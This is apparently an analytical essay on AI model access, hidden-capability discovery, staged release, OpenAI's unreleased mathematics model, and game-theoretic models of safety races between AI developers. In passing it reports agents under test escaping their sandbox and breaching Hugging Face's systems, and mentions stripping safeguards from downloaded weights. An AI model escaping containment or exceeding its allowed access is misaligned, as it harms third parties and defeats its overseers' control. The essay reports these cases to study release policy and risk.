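This premise has better evidence. After Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in early 2023, outsiders produced new variants of the model, with only days between major developments. Some trained it to follow instructions, others adapted it to handle images, and one developer got it running on a Pixel 6 phone at five tokens per second. Almost none of this work would have been possible with prompt access alone. An internal Google memo that leaked that May claimed that open-source developers were "lapping" the company.

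Most of these advances, however, made a known ability cheaper or easier to use. Running a language model on a phone, for example, mainly lets people use the model in more places. It does not show that the weights contained an unexpected ability.

Fine-tuning, the most important tool for finding hidden capabilities, is possible with downloaded models and some hosted ones. Downloading a model also lets people change its internals, combine it with other models and experiment indefinitely without being monitored. They can remove its safeguards and see abilities that a hosted version would refuse to display. Access to a download therefore helps people find capabilities that refusals conceal or that need substantial further training, but a patient user of a hosted model may be equally able to find the rest.

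### What the developer can see and take back

The premise about control is the strongest of the three, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a downloaded one. Gating downloads doesn't change this, since it only gives the developer a list of who took a copy.

But Brammer is too confident that a developer will notice an unexpected capability in a hosted model. Logs record what users asked and what the model answered, but the developer has to know roughly what to look for to spot a new capability in one exchange among millions. It doesn't know this when the capability is unforeseen. The state-sponsored group that built an espionage system around Claude Code in 2025 was using a hosted product.

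Revoking access also has less effect than it seems. Users keep the outputs they already have, and they remember what worked. A trick that drew out a capability in one model may work on another, and since open-weight models follow the best hosted ones after a lag, revoking access may only delay use of the capability. The delay can still be valuable if someone uses it, for instance, to fix the software that the capability would have helped to attack.

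A developer also does not fully control a model that it keeps to itself. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. No outsider needed access for this to happen. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable systems, and according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Brammer's rating for Level 0 is too low for agents that can act on other people's computers during a test, though it may have been reasonable for the models of 2023, which mostly produced text.

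### Discovery and recall in an invented example

To see how these premises interact, suppose a model has one hidden capability, and each team that works with the model has a 0.002 probability (a made-up figure) of finding it in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* teams miss it in a month is 0.998^*n*, so the chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − 0.998^*n*. The average wait in months is 1 / (1 − 0.998^*n*).

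| Teams with access | Chance of discovery in a month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 internal teams | 9.5% | 10.5 months |
| 500 partner teams | 63% | 1.6 months |
| 10,000 outside teams | almost 100% | found in the first month |

Having more teams is an even greater advantage when a capability is harder to find. If each team has a 0.0002 probability of finding it in a given month, the internal teams would take more than eight years on average and the outside teams about five weeks.

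The developer is then unlikely to make the discovery first. If it has 50 teams and there are 10,000 equally skilled outside teams, its chance of being first is about 0.5%. With 500 partner teams instead, the chance is 9%. What happens next depends on who makes the discovery and whether the developer can still change anything.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 outside teams would exploit the capability and keep quiet about it. There is an 18% chance that at least one of them finds it in the first month. About 20 teams will find it that month, and nearly all of them will be honest. If they report it and the developer blocks the capability at the end of the month, the hostile teams will have had an 18% chance of a few weeks' use. If the weights are on everyone's machines, the developer can't block the capability, and once the discovery becomes public, all 100 hostile teams can use it for as long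 as they like.

Discovering a capability quickly therefore helps most when someone can switch off access to it. Once a model has been downloaded, fast discovery still helps because other people can prepare their defences and the developer can hold back its next model, but both are slower than switching off access.

The example makes discovery look easier than it is. Real teams read the same papers and run the same tests, so they tend to miss the same things. 50 internal teams with similar training may find no more than ten independent teams would. Teams also differ in what they can try. If the capability appears only after fine-tuning, 10,000 teams that can only send prompts will never find it, while 50 that can fine-tune eventually will.

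### Which gap grows and which shrinks

Wider access tends to shrink the elicitation gap, because more attempts raise the best performance anyone has demonstrated. It also tends to shrink the adoption gap, since people can't use a model they can't reach. Releasing a model to everyone also removes the developer's private lead in that model. But if the model can be downloaded, wider access increases the risk that Brammer rates, of a discovery that nobody can correct. The claims that openness reduces overhang and that it increases overhang may therefore both be right, because they are about different things.

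Narrow access, by contrast, leaves most of the elicitation gap in place and adds unreleased capability, and both can reach the public at once. In the invented example, a developer that tests its model internally for six months has a 45% chance of finding the hidden capability. In the other 55% of cases, it launches the model without knowing about the capability, and if the launch brings in the 10,000 outside teams, some of them find it within the month. The public then has the hidden capability as well as all the known ones the developer had kept back.

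### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The clearest recent case of unreleased capability comes from mathematics. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 8 September it published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a claimed solution to the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Willison (2026), agents running the model had reached the solution on 5 September after about 88 hours of work, when the model had been in training for eight days.

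By 21 September, OpenAI's unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, which OpenAI had expanded because the model had become too capable for its existing mathematics tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but one agent answering one prompt produced nearly all of the new results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of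 math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but on 29 November, twelve weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the company's mathematics model as not yet public. In the meantime, outsiders had something close to Level 1 access. They knew the capability existed and could read the model's output, but they could not try the model on their own problems.

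The case also counts against the working group's view that third parties make most discoveries. OpenAI says the pace of the model's progress surprised its own mathematicians. If so, the developer had not foreseen this capability, and insiders found it in a fully closed model within days. They were looking in an obvious area, with thousands of hard problems and a great deal of computing power. A company is less likely to discover abilities in subjects where it has no experts and no tests.

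It is much harder to say how far the internal model is ahead of public ones. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had worked on related fluid problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a breakthrough of their own on 15 August. Meta says that mathematicians solved five open problems with its Muse Spark model through the ordinary chat window. Skilled people can evidently do research mathematics with released models, so part of the apparent lead may come from the effort OpenAI put into the evaluation. To measure the lead properly, OpenAI would have to give the same 4,000 problems to GPT-6 Astra with the same computing budget and publish both sets of results, including the failures, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT has already asked for.

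The results also vary in reliability. About 42% of the main ones have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after experts found a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. Even if many fail, the rest would be far more than the public had seen from any released model at once.

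The mathematics model followed other internal OpenAI models in 2026. In February, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described running one on ten research problems. In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that it had found while evaluating an unreleased model. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results came from an internal version of Astra about a month before the public could use it. At least in mathematics, OpenAI's internal models normally seem to be ahead of those the public can use.

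The October release shows how a jump of this kind can affect a field. The Association for Human Mathematics said that publishing more than 700 files at once demonstrated power rather than scholarship, and it asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. But the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas spoke of a new era. Both were reacting to finished results. The model's release will be a second jump, because anyone with an account may then be able to produce more of them.

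### Staged release

Staged release is meant to let more people examine a model while the developer can still change its mind. The developer starts with a small group or a limited version, and widens access as long as testers find nothing alarming. In the invented example, suppose the 50 internal teams have the model for six months and 500 partner teams then join them for two. The chance that someone finds the hidden capability before the public launch is then 94%, compared with 55% for eight months of internal testing alone.

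The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, the usual precedent for the practice, worked differently because each stage was a download of a larger version. OpenAI could withhold the next version but could not recall those it had already released. According to Brammer, the staged release increased OpenAI's confidence in the model's safety. But testers were examining a weaker model than the one that would follow, so they could not find capabilities that appear only in the largest version.

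Today the term usually means giving the same hosted model to more and more people, sometimes with fine-tuning switched off at first, as with the restricted releases of 2026. The developer can still withdraw the model at every stage. Sceptics reply that most new models improve only slightly on those already available, so there is little new to find in an early stage. This is a fair objection for a routine update, but a weaker one for a model whose performance OpenAI itself called a "step change". A harder problem is that users build their own software around a model, and a developer can hardly prevent this without making the model useless to them. Users will therefore try some combinations of model and software for the first time only after the general launch.

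For a developer that intends to publish a model's weights, the order of the release stages matters more than their number. A period of wide hosted access, with fine-tuning allowed, would let most of the outsiders who might discover unknown capabilities use the model while the developer can still withdraw it. Publishing the weights ends the staged release and removes that option, regardless of what has been discovered by then.

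Choosing early testers also creates problems. An advisory panel that OpenAI set up after the Navier–Stokes announcement recommended that AI companies not pick individuals for priority access to results. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the panel's reasons, which include unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. The panel was discussing mathematical results, but biased selection is equally a problem when a company chooses who tests a model. The company will tend to choose people it already knows, who are likely to look where its own staff have looked. In the example, 500 partners chosen this way would be equivalent to fewer than 500 independent teams.

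OpenAI's handling of its results since September allows a rough comparison. It published the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean version of the proof, and within a month a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had shown that the two do not match. Hansen still believes that the Lean code contains a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* contrasts this with a later proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI gave that 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, so nobody else can check it for mistakes yet.

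## What a race to the bottom is, and the basic model of one

A developer that spends months testing a model or releasing it in stages gives its rivals time to launch first. Brammer describes a race to the bottom as a situation in which a crowded field gives leading developers an incentive to cut corners. That wording covers the temptation but leaves out the race, since a careless monopolist cuts corners too. A stricter definition has three conditions:

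- a developer that lowers its safety gains ground on its rivals;
- the rivals respond by lowering theirs;
- all the developers end up worse off, in their own estimation, than if none had lowered its safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the term "race to the bottom" wherever firms gain by cutting safety and thereby encourage competitors to do the same. Such a race also leaves the developers themselves worse off, which explains why they might want help stopping. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, therefore treat it as a collective action problem, in which competition leads companies to take more risk than they would like.

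Whether a contest meets this definition can depend on a single number. In a game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two teams each play safe or unsafe throughout. If both play safe, each earns 59. If both play unsafe, each earns 68 but loses everything with probability p. An unsafe team facing a safe one earns 121.6, with the same chance of losing it, and the safe team gets 5.4. The equilibria change as p rises:

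| Chance of disaster from unsafe play (p) | Equilibrium | Race to the bottom? |
|---|---|---|
| below 13% | both unsafe | no, because both expect more than they would from playing safe together |
| 13% to 51% | both unsafe | yes |
| 51% to 92% | both safe, or both unsafe | only if they end up unsafe |
| above 92% | both safe | no |

In the top row, neither team has any reason to regret the outcome, but a disaster might also hurt people who never joined the race, so a contest can be bad for the public without being a race to the bottom among developers. Between 51% and 92%, the teams have a problem of trust, as the two developers in the earlier testing game did once the reward for being the only one to cut fell to 2.5.

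### Three boundaries

Most competition between AI companies is over prices, features and quality, and does not affect safety. Competition is harder to classify when it loosens safeguards that are too strict. Suppose Anthropic attracted customers by loosening the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which catch some harmless requests, and OpenAI then loosened its own. This would be ordinary competition over quality if the only effect were fewer pointless refusals, but a race to the bottom if the looser classifiers also let through cyberattacks that damaged both companies. The companies might not know which it would be when they made the change.

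Speed alone doesn't make a race to the bottom either. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a winner-takes-all race in which each team wants the largest possible lead over its best rival. The teams choose only whether to open their models to others. They can't race to the bottom because they have no safety level to lower.

The distinction between moving faster and cutting safety disappears if speed is itself the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. That firm could keep all its tests and safety staff and still make the world less safe by moving faster. To calculate whether an extra month would reduce the danger, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) weighs what safety researchers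 would learn in that month against another month of exposure to the models already in use. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and going faster would not count as cutting safety.

Competition can also raise safety. Customers who can judge how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and its maker also risks lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation. But customers have less reason to pay for the safety of people who didn't buy the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault that threatened pedestrians as well as drivers. An AI company could likewise compete to make its product more reliable for customers while neglecting its misuse against everybody else. The definition therefore has to specify whose safety is meant, because one market may be racing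 upwards on one kind of safety and downwards on another.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The standard formal account is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which researchers usually cite in its 2016 journal version. In its model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only one can succeed.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

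A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, as long as there is no disaster, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 1, a team with no ability that takes no precautions ties with the most able team possible taking every precaution, since both score 0. At μ = 10, taking no precautions makes up for only a tenth of the range in ability.

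### Teams that know nothing about capabilities

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s. To find s, suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams.
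2. Each additional win replaces a win by a rival. Either project would have succeeded with probability s, and the team values its own success at e more than a rival's. An additional win is therefore worth se, and the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
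4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives **s = μ/(en)**.

If μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en). When there are two teams and μ and e are both 1, safety and risk are both 0.50. If e is 0.5 instead, safety is 1 and there is no risk.

Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams can reach the equilibrium gradually, through a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others. In the two-team case with e = 1, a team whose rival takes every precaution does best by choosing a safety level of 0.82. The rival's best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, and the replies approach 0.50. At that level, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, whereas it would have been 0.50 if both had kept to total safety. The example meets all three conditions for a race to the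 bottom.

### Teams that know more

With private information, each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. It chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. A more capable team is more careful than a weak one because it expects to win anyway and has a lot to lose from a disaster. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is half of capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability is two thirds on average, so average safety is one third and the disaster risk is 0.67.

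With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's choice of safety depends on the capability gap Δ between it and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must choose safety below s − Δ to overtake it. Its chance of avoiding disaster, and so its expected payoff, would then be less than s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a gap of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

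Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might draw, with μ = 1, the disaster risks are:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The model is useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but its results aren't forecasts. Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry, and the risks fall steeply if ability matters more than recklessness.

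### Why more teams usually raise the risk

When teams know nothing about capabilities, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or ten. But with more rivals, its AI is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster, so the team has less reason to avoid the cut. When capabilities are public, extra teams make a close runner-up more likely. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks from a third with two teams to a sixth with five (at μ = 1).

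With private information, however, adding teams can lower the risk. If ability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the disaster risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still think that splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations, and that encouraging them to merge is generally the better policy.

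Other models support the general result by different routes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose from achieving artificial general intelligence. Gan also finds that each lab races harder as labs are added, as long as the industry's total hazard at a given level of research effort stays the same. If every new lab instead brings its own hazard, each lab may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

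### Why information usually raises the risk

In the model, the no-information case is never riskier than the others, because a team that doesn't know its own capability can't discover that it is weak and needs to take risks, or that a rival is just behind.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas don't fully support the claim in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other and themselves. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 0.56 to 0.42 when private knowledge becomes public. A leader that sees a wide gap can be careful, and a laggard that sees the same gap may stop trying to overtake. At high enmity, and where ability matters more, public knowledge raises the risk. With e = 1 and μ = 2, it rises from 0.33 to 0.42. When knowledge is public, a team has to worry about any close rival, and close pairs are more common than fields in which every team is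 weak.

*Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to the model and finds that publicity becomes safer than secrecy when a small lead is far from certain to win. The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can accelerate a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build a larger arsenal without skipping precautions.

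### Whose safety counts, and who wins

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a loser's recklessness does no harm. Real developers can do damage before anyone has won, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions can also affect safety. If both teams' precautions matter equally, the formula halves safety to 0.25 for two teams with no information, μ = 1 and e = 1, when the higher score is certain to win. The disaster risk rises from 0.50 to 0.75. At e = 0.5, the risk rises from 0 to 0.25. Teams are less careful because part of a team's precautions now protects a rival's success, which the team values less than its own.

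Gan extends this with a model in which a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. A lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but considers only its own share of the added danger. In his main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A limit on research that applied to all three would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose that pace. The comparison shows how much restraint could achieve in such a world, but it is not evidence that the actual industry resembles it.

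By contrast, the assumption that the highest score always wins tends to make the model overstate risk. If luck can also decide the race, cutting safety gives a less certain advantage, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk is usually lower.

### Does safety cost speed?

In the basic model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. Askell and colleagues give reasons to expect some tradeoff of this kind. Developers have to pay for testing, better data and research into a system's effects on society, and the work takes time. A safe product may also perform less well, like a self-driving car with a speed limit, and a company may have to give up a profitable product.

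Later models mostly assume this trade-off. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that follow safety procedures pay an extra cost and advance more slowly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that safety reduces capability and gives a government only two options, pausing completely or racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Real developers have many options in between, such as delaying one release or leaving out one dangerous function.

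Gan attributes the trade-off to limited chips, which labs must divide among safety research, capability research and customers. In his scenario, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. The common limit on research lowers it far more. If that is roughly right, safety researchers mainly lack time to learn, and a company can't make up for haste just by giving them more chips. The result depends on his assumption that safety research has diminishing returns to computing.

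But some precautions save time or help sales. Better containment, for example, might have spared OpenAI its training pause after that break-in, and a coding agent that never deletes a customer's files is both safer and easier to sell. A selfish developer would take such precautions without any agreement, even in a fierce race. The trade-off begins with precautions that cost the company more than they return to it. Treating all safety as a cost therefore exaggerates how much of it a race would destroy, though the precautions most at risk are those that mainly protect outsiders.

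### One race or many rounds

The teams in the basic model choose their level of safety once, and the race ends when one team builds an AI. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams earn money from intermediate products in every round, in proportion to their speed. A team that falls behind in one round still has an income and another chance, and it can respond to what its rivals did.

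The problem changes when firms can respond to each other's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and going further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expressed roughly this preference at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined, Hassabis said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

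*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can slow down or speed up at any time. They can either race or keep pace with safety research. When the hazard is low, only racing can be sustained. When it is intermediate, the firms may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, they can sustain only restraint, because neither gains by racing towards a disaster that would destroy its own profits. A firm that starts racing can't count on keeping its lead, since the other will race to catch up. The model assumes that the firms know how high the hazard is. Real developers disagree about this, and a firm that thinks the danger is low may keep racing when its rival would prefer to stop.

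In a single race, knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut safety. Once firms can respond to each other, information can also help, because a firm that sees its rival stop can stop as well. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. In *Racing to Ruin*, if news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until a disaster occurs. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can lead each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and so prevent an early halt that would otherwise have been possible.

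Armstrong and colleagues suggested that, where enmity is high or ability matters a lot, it might be safer for teams to keep their private knowledge secret. That advice suits a single race in which no team can react to the others. Among firms that watch each other for years, the same secrecy could remove the evidence each firm needs before it will risk slowing down.

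## Why the winner-takes-all assumption raises the risk

Brammer's conclusion about racing holds only if the winner takes the market, which she assumes without argument. The phrase "winner takes all" can cover three separate assumptions:

- the loser gets little or nothing (the prize);
- a small lead in performance settles who wins (decisiveness);
- the winner stays ahead (persistence).

Any one of these claims can be true without the others. In a lottery, one player gets everything, but someone with twice as many tickets as anyone else will probably still lose. In a sprint, the fastest runner nearly always wins, but may lose the next race.

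All three affect the same calculation. When a developer cuts its safety a little, its expected gain is roughly

**increase in its chance of winning × (value of winning − value of losing)**

and the price is a higher chance of disaster. Decisiveness raises the first factor. The prize determines the second, and persistence enlarges it because the winner collects for longer. Since the factors multiply, making either of them small removes most of the temptation.

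Developers might race even if none of the three assumptions held. Gan divides the incentive to race into impatience for the benefits of AI, disregard for the danger to others, and the gain from beating a rival. If developers expected to share the gains, the third part would weaken, but the first two would remain.

### How little the loser gets

In the basic model, enmity (e) is the loss a team suffers when a rival succeeds, which includes losing the prize. If the loser gets a fraction q of the winner's payoff, then e = 1 − q. For two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with μ = 1, equilibrium safety is 1/(2e), capped at 1. The disaster risk is therefore 50% if the loser gets nothing, 33% if it gets a quarter of the winner's payoff, and zero if it gets half.

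The teams' choice of safety here depends on how the prize is divided, not on its size. If AI were worth ten times as much to winner and loser alike, the teams would choose the same level of safety, because they would also lose ten times as much in a disaster. The size does matter if a disaster does damage beyond the loss of the prize, because a larger prize makes that damage relatively smaller.

Enmity may also be high for reasons other than money. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the rivals may already be hostile, or that the technology may leave the loser badly exposed. They argue that the US government set aside some of Robert Oppenheimer's concerns about the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one first, and that it would presumably have taken less risk if the rival had been Britain. But a race to build the next fighter jet should cause little corner-cutting, even between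 bitter enemies, because the loser ends up only slightly worse off.

A developer that distrusts its rival may therefore race hard even in a market with room for both. But setting e = 1 makes losing as bad as a disaster. That is an extreme value for a company, even if the winner takes the whole market, because its staff and owners would survive losing but might not survive a disaster.

### How surely a small lead wins

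In the basic model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a contest function, which turns two scores into a probability. If a and b are the scores of teams A and B (capability minus safety, as before), then

**chance that A wins = exp(m·a) / (exp(m·a) + exp(m·b))**

where m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever the scores. As m grows, luck matters less, and when m is infinite the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one.

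In the no-information case with two teams, equilibrium safety becomes 1/(2eD), again up to 1, where D is the rate at which a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning. If the higher score always wins, D is 1/μ, which gives the earlier formula. Luck makes D smaller. With μ = 1 and e = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, the results are:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Equilibrium safety | Disaster risk |
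|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| infinite | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A team can gain a lead of 0.1 over an equal rival by dropping a tenth of all possible precautions. At m = 2, this raises its chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, and both teams take every precaution even though the loser gets nothing. So a winner-takes-all prize alone is not enough to make this race dangerous. Most of the increase in risk comes between m = 2 and m = 10, well before the outcome is certain.

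When luck matters more, a weak and careless team also wins more often, which by itself raises the risk, but the teams' extra caution usually outweighs this. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when teams know only their own capability or nobody's, risk always rises with decisiveness, except where the risk is zero. When every team's capability is public, they prove only that the risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in a coin toss. In their simulations of the public case, risk climbs steeply with decisiveness (m), then declines slightly once m passes 20.

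Decisiveness, m, also determines whether a race is riskier when rivals know each other's capabilities. With Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustrative values of μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. At that level, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. A small cut in safety affects the chance of winning most when two teams know they are level. This effect is proportional to m, so both teams quickly become more careful as m falls. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability has to consider all the rivals it might face, many of them well ahead or well behind, so a lower m changes its choice less.

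The history of the atomic bomb fits the claim about decisiveness fairly well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast quite accurately how long a bomb would take, and by 1944 spending on the Manhattan Project had reached 0.4% of US GDP. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which raised the stakes as well as the pace. The first test went ahead although Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable, so the test is weak evidence that anybody skipped a precaution.

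### Whether the winner stays ahead

The basic model ends when one team succeeds, so nobody can catch up with the winner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) allows the lead to be anything from slight to almost total. In its model, two firms each have a finished product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product in period 1, or spend that period testing and release it in period 2 if the tests find nothing wrong. Cutting safety here means releasing before testing.

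A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product causes a disaster in the period it is released, and the firm then pays a liability L and withdraws it. Two firms that release at the same time each get half the market, with half the profit or half the liability. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other arrives, where k ranges from 0.5 (no advantage) to 1 (the first firm keeps everyone). Payoffs in period 2 count δ times as much as those in period 1, so a high δ represents a long future market. Together, k and δ represent how persistent the first firm's advantage is.

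As an invented example, suppose each product has a 0.3 chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two products' risks is 0.5, L is 3, δ is 2 and testing is perfect. A firm that releases early and alone has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 in period 1. Testing would reveal everything that an early release does, so the two firms together do best if both wait.

However, each firm also wants to be first. If both products are safe, a firm that releases early alone gets a share k of the later market instead of half. Its expected gain is δ·μSS·(k − ½), where μSS is the chance that both products are safe, here 0.595. The gain is therefore 1.19 × (k − ½). A firm whose rival releases early gains the same amount by also releasing early, because it then keeps half the later market instead of 1 − k.

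The cost of releasing early depends on what the rival does. It is 0.2 for a firm that releases alone, but only 0.1 each if both do, because they share the market and therefore the expected loss. This gives two thresholds for k. Early release by both becomes an equilibrium when the gain exceeds 0.1, at k = 0.58, and it is the only equilibrium once the gain exceeds 0.2, at k = 0.67. The table shows one firm's total payoff over both periods:

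| Share kept (k) | Both wait | It releases early, alone | It waits, rival releases early | Both release early | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.805 | 0.665 | 0.746 | 0.705 | both wait |
| 0.60 | 0.805 | 0.724 | 0.686 | 0.705 | both wait, or both release early |
| 0.70 | 0.805 | 0.843 | 0.567 | 0.705 | both release early |
| 0.90 | 0.805 | 1.081 | 0.329 | 0.705 | both release early |

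Choi and colleagues attribute the outcome between the thresholds to fear of missing out. At k = 0.60, a firm that expects its rival to wait gets 0.805 by waiting too and 0.724 by releasing early. If it expects the rival to release early, it gets 0.705 by doing the same and 0.686 by waiting. Neither firm wants to start the race, but each will join if it thinks the other is about to. Above k = 0.67, each firm releases early whatever it expects, so trust no longer helps.

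If both firms release early, each loses 0.1, whatever the value of k. Neither is first, so neither gets the share k that gave them a reason to release early, which makes this a race to the bottom in the strict sense.

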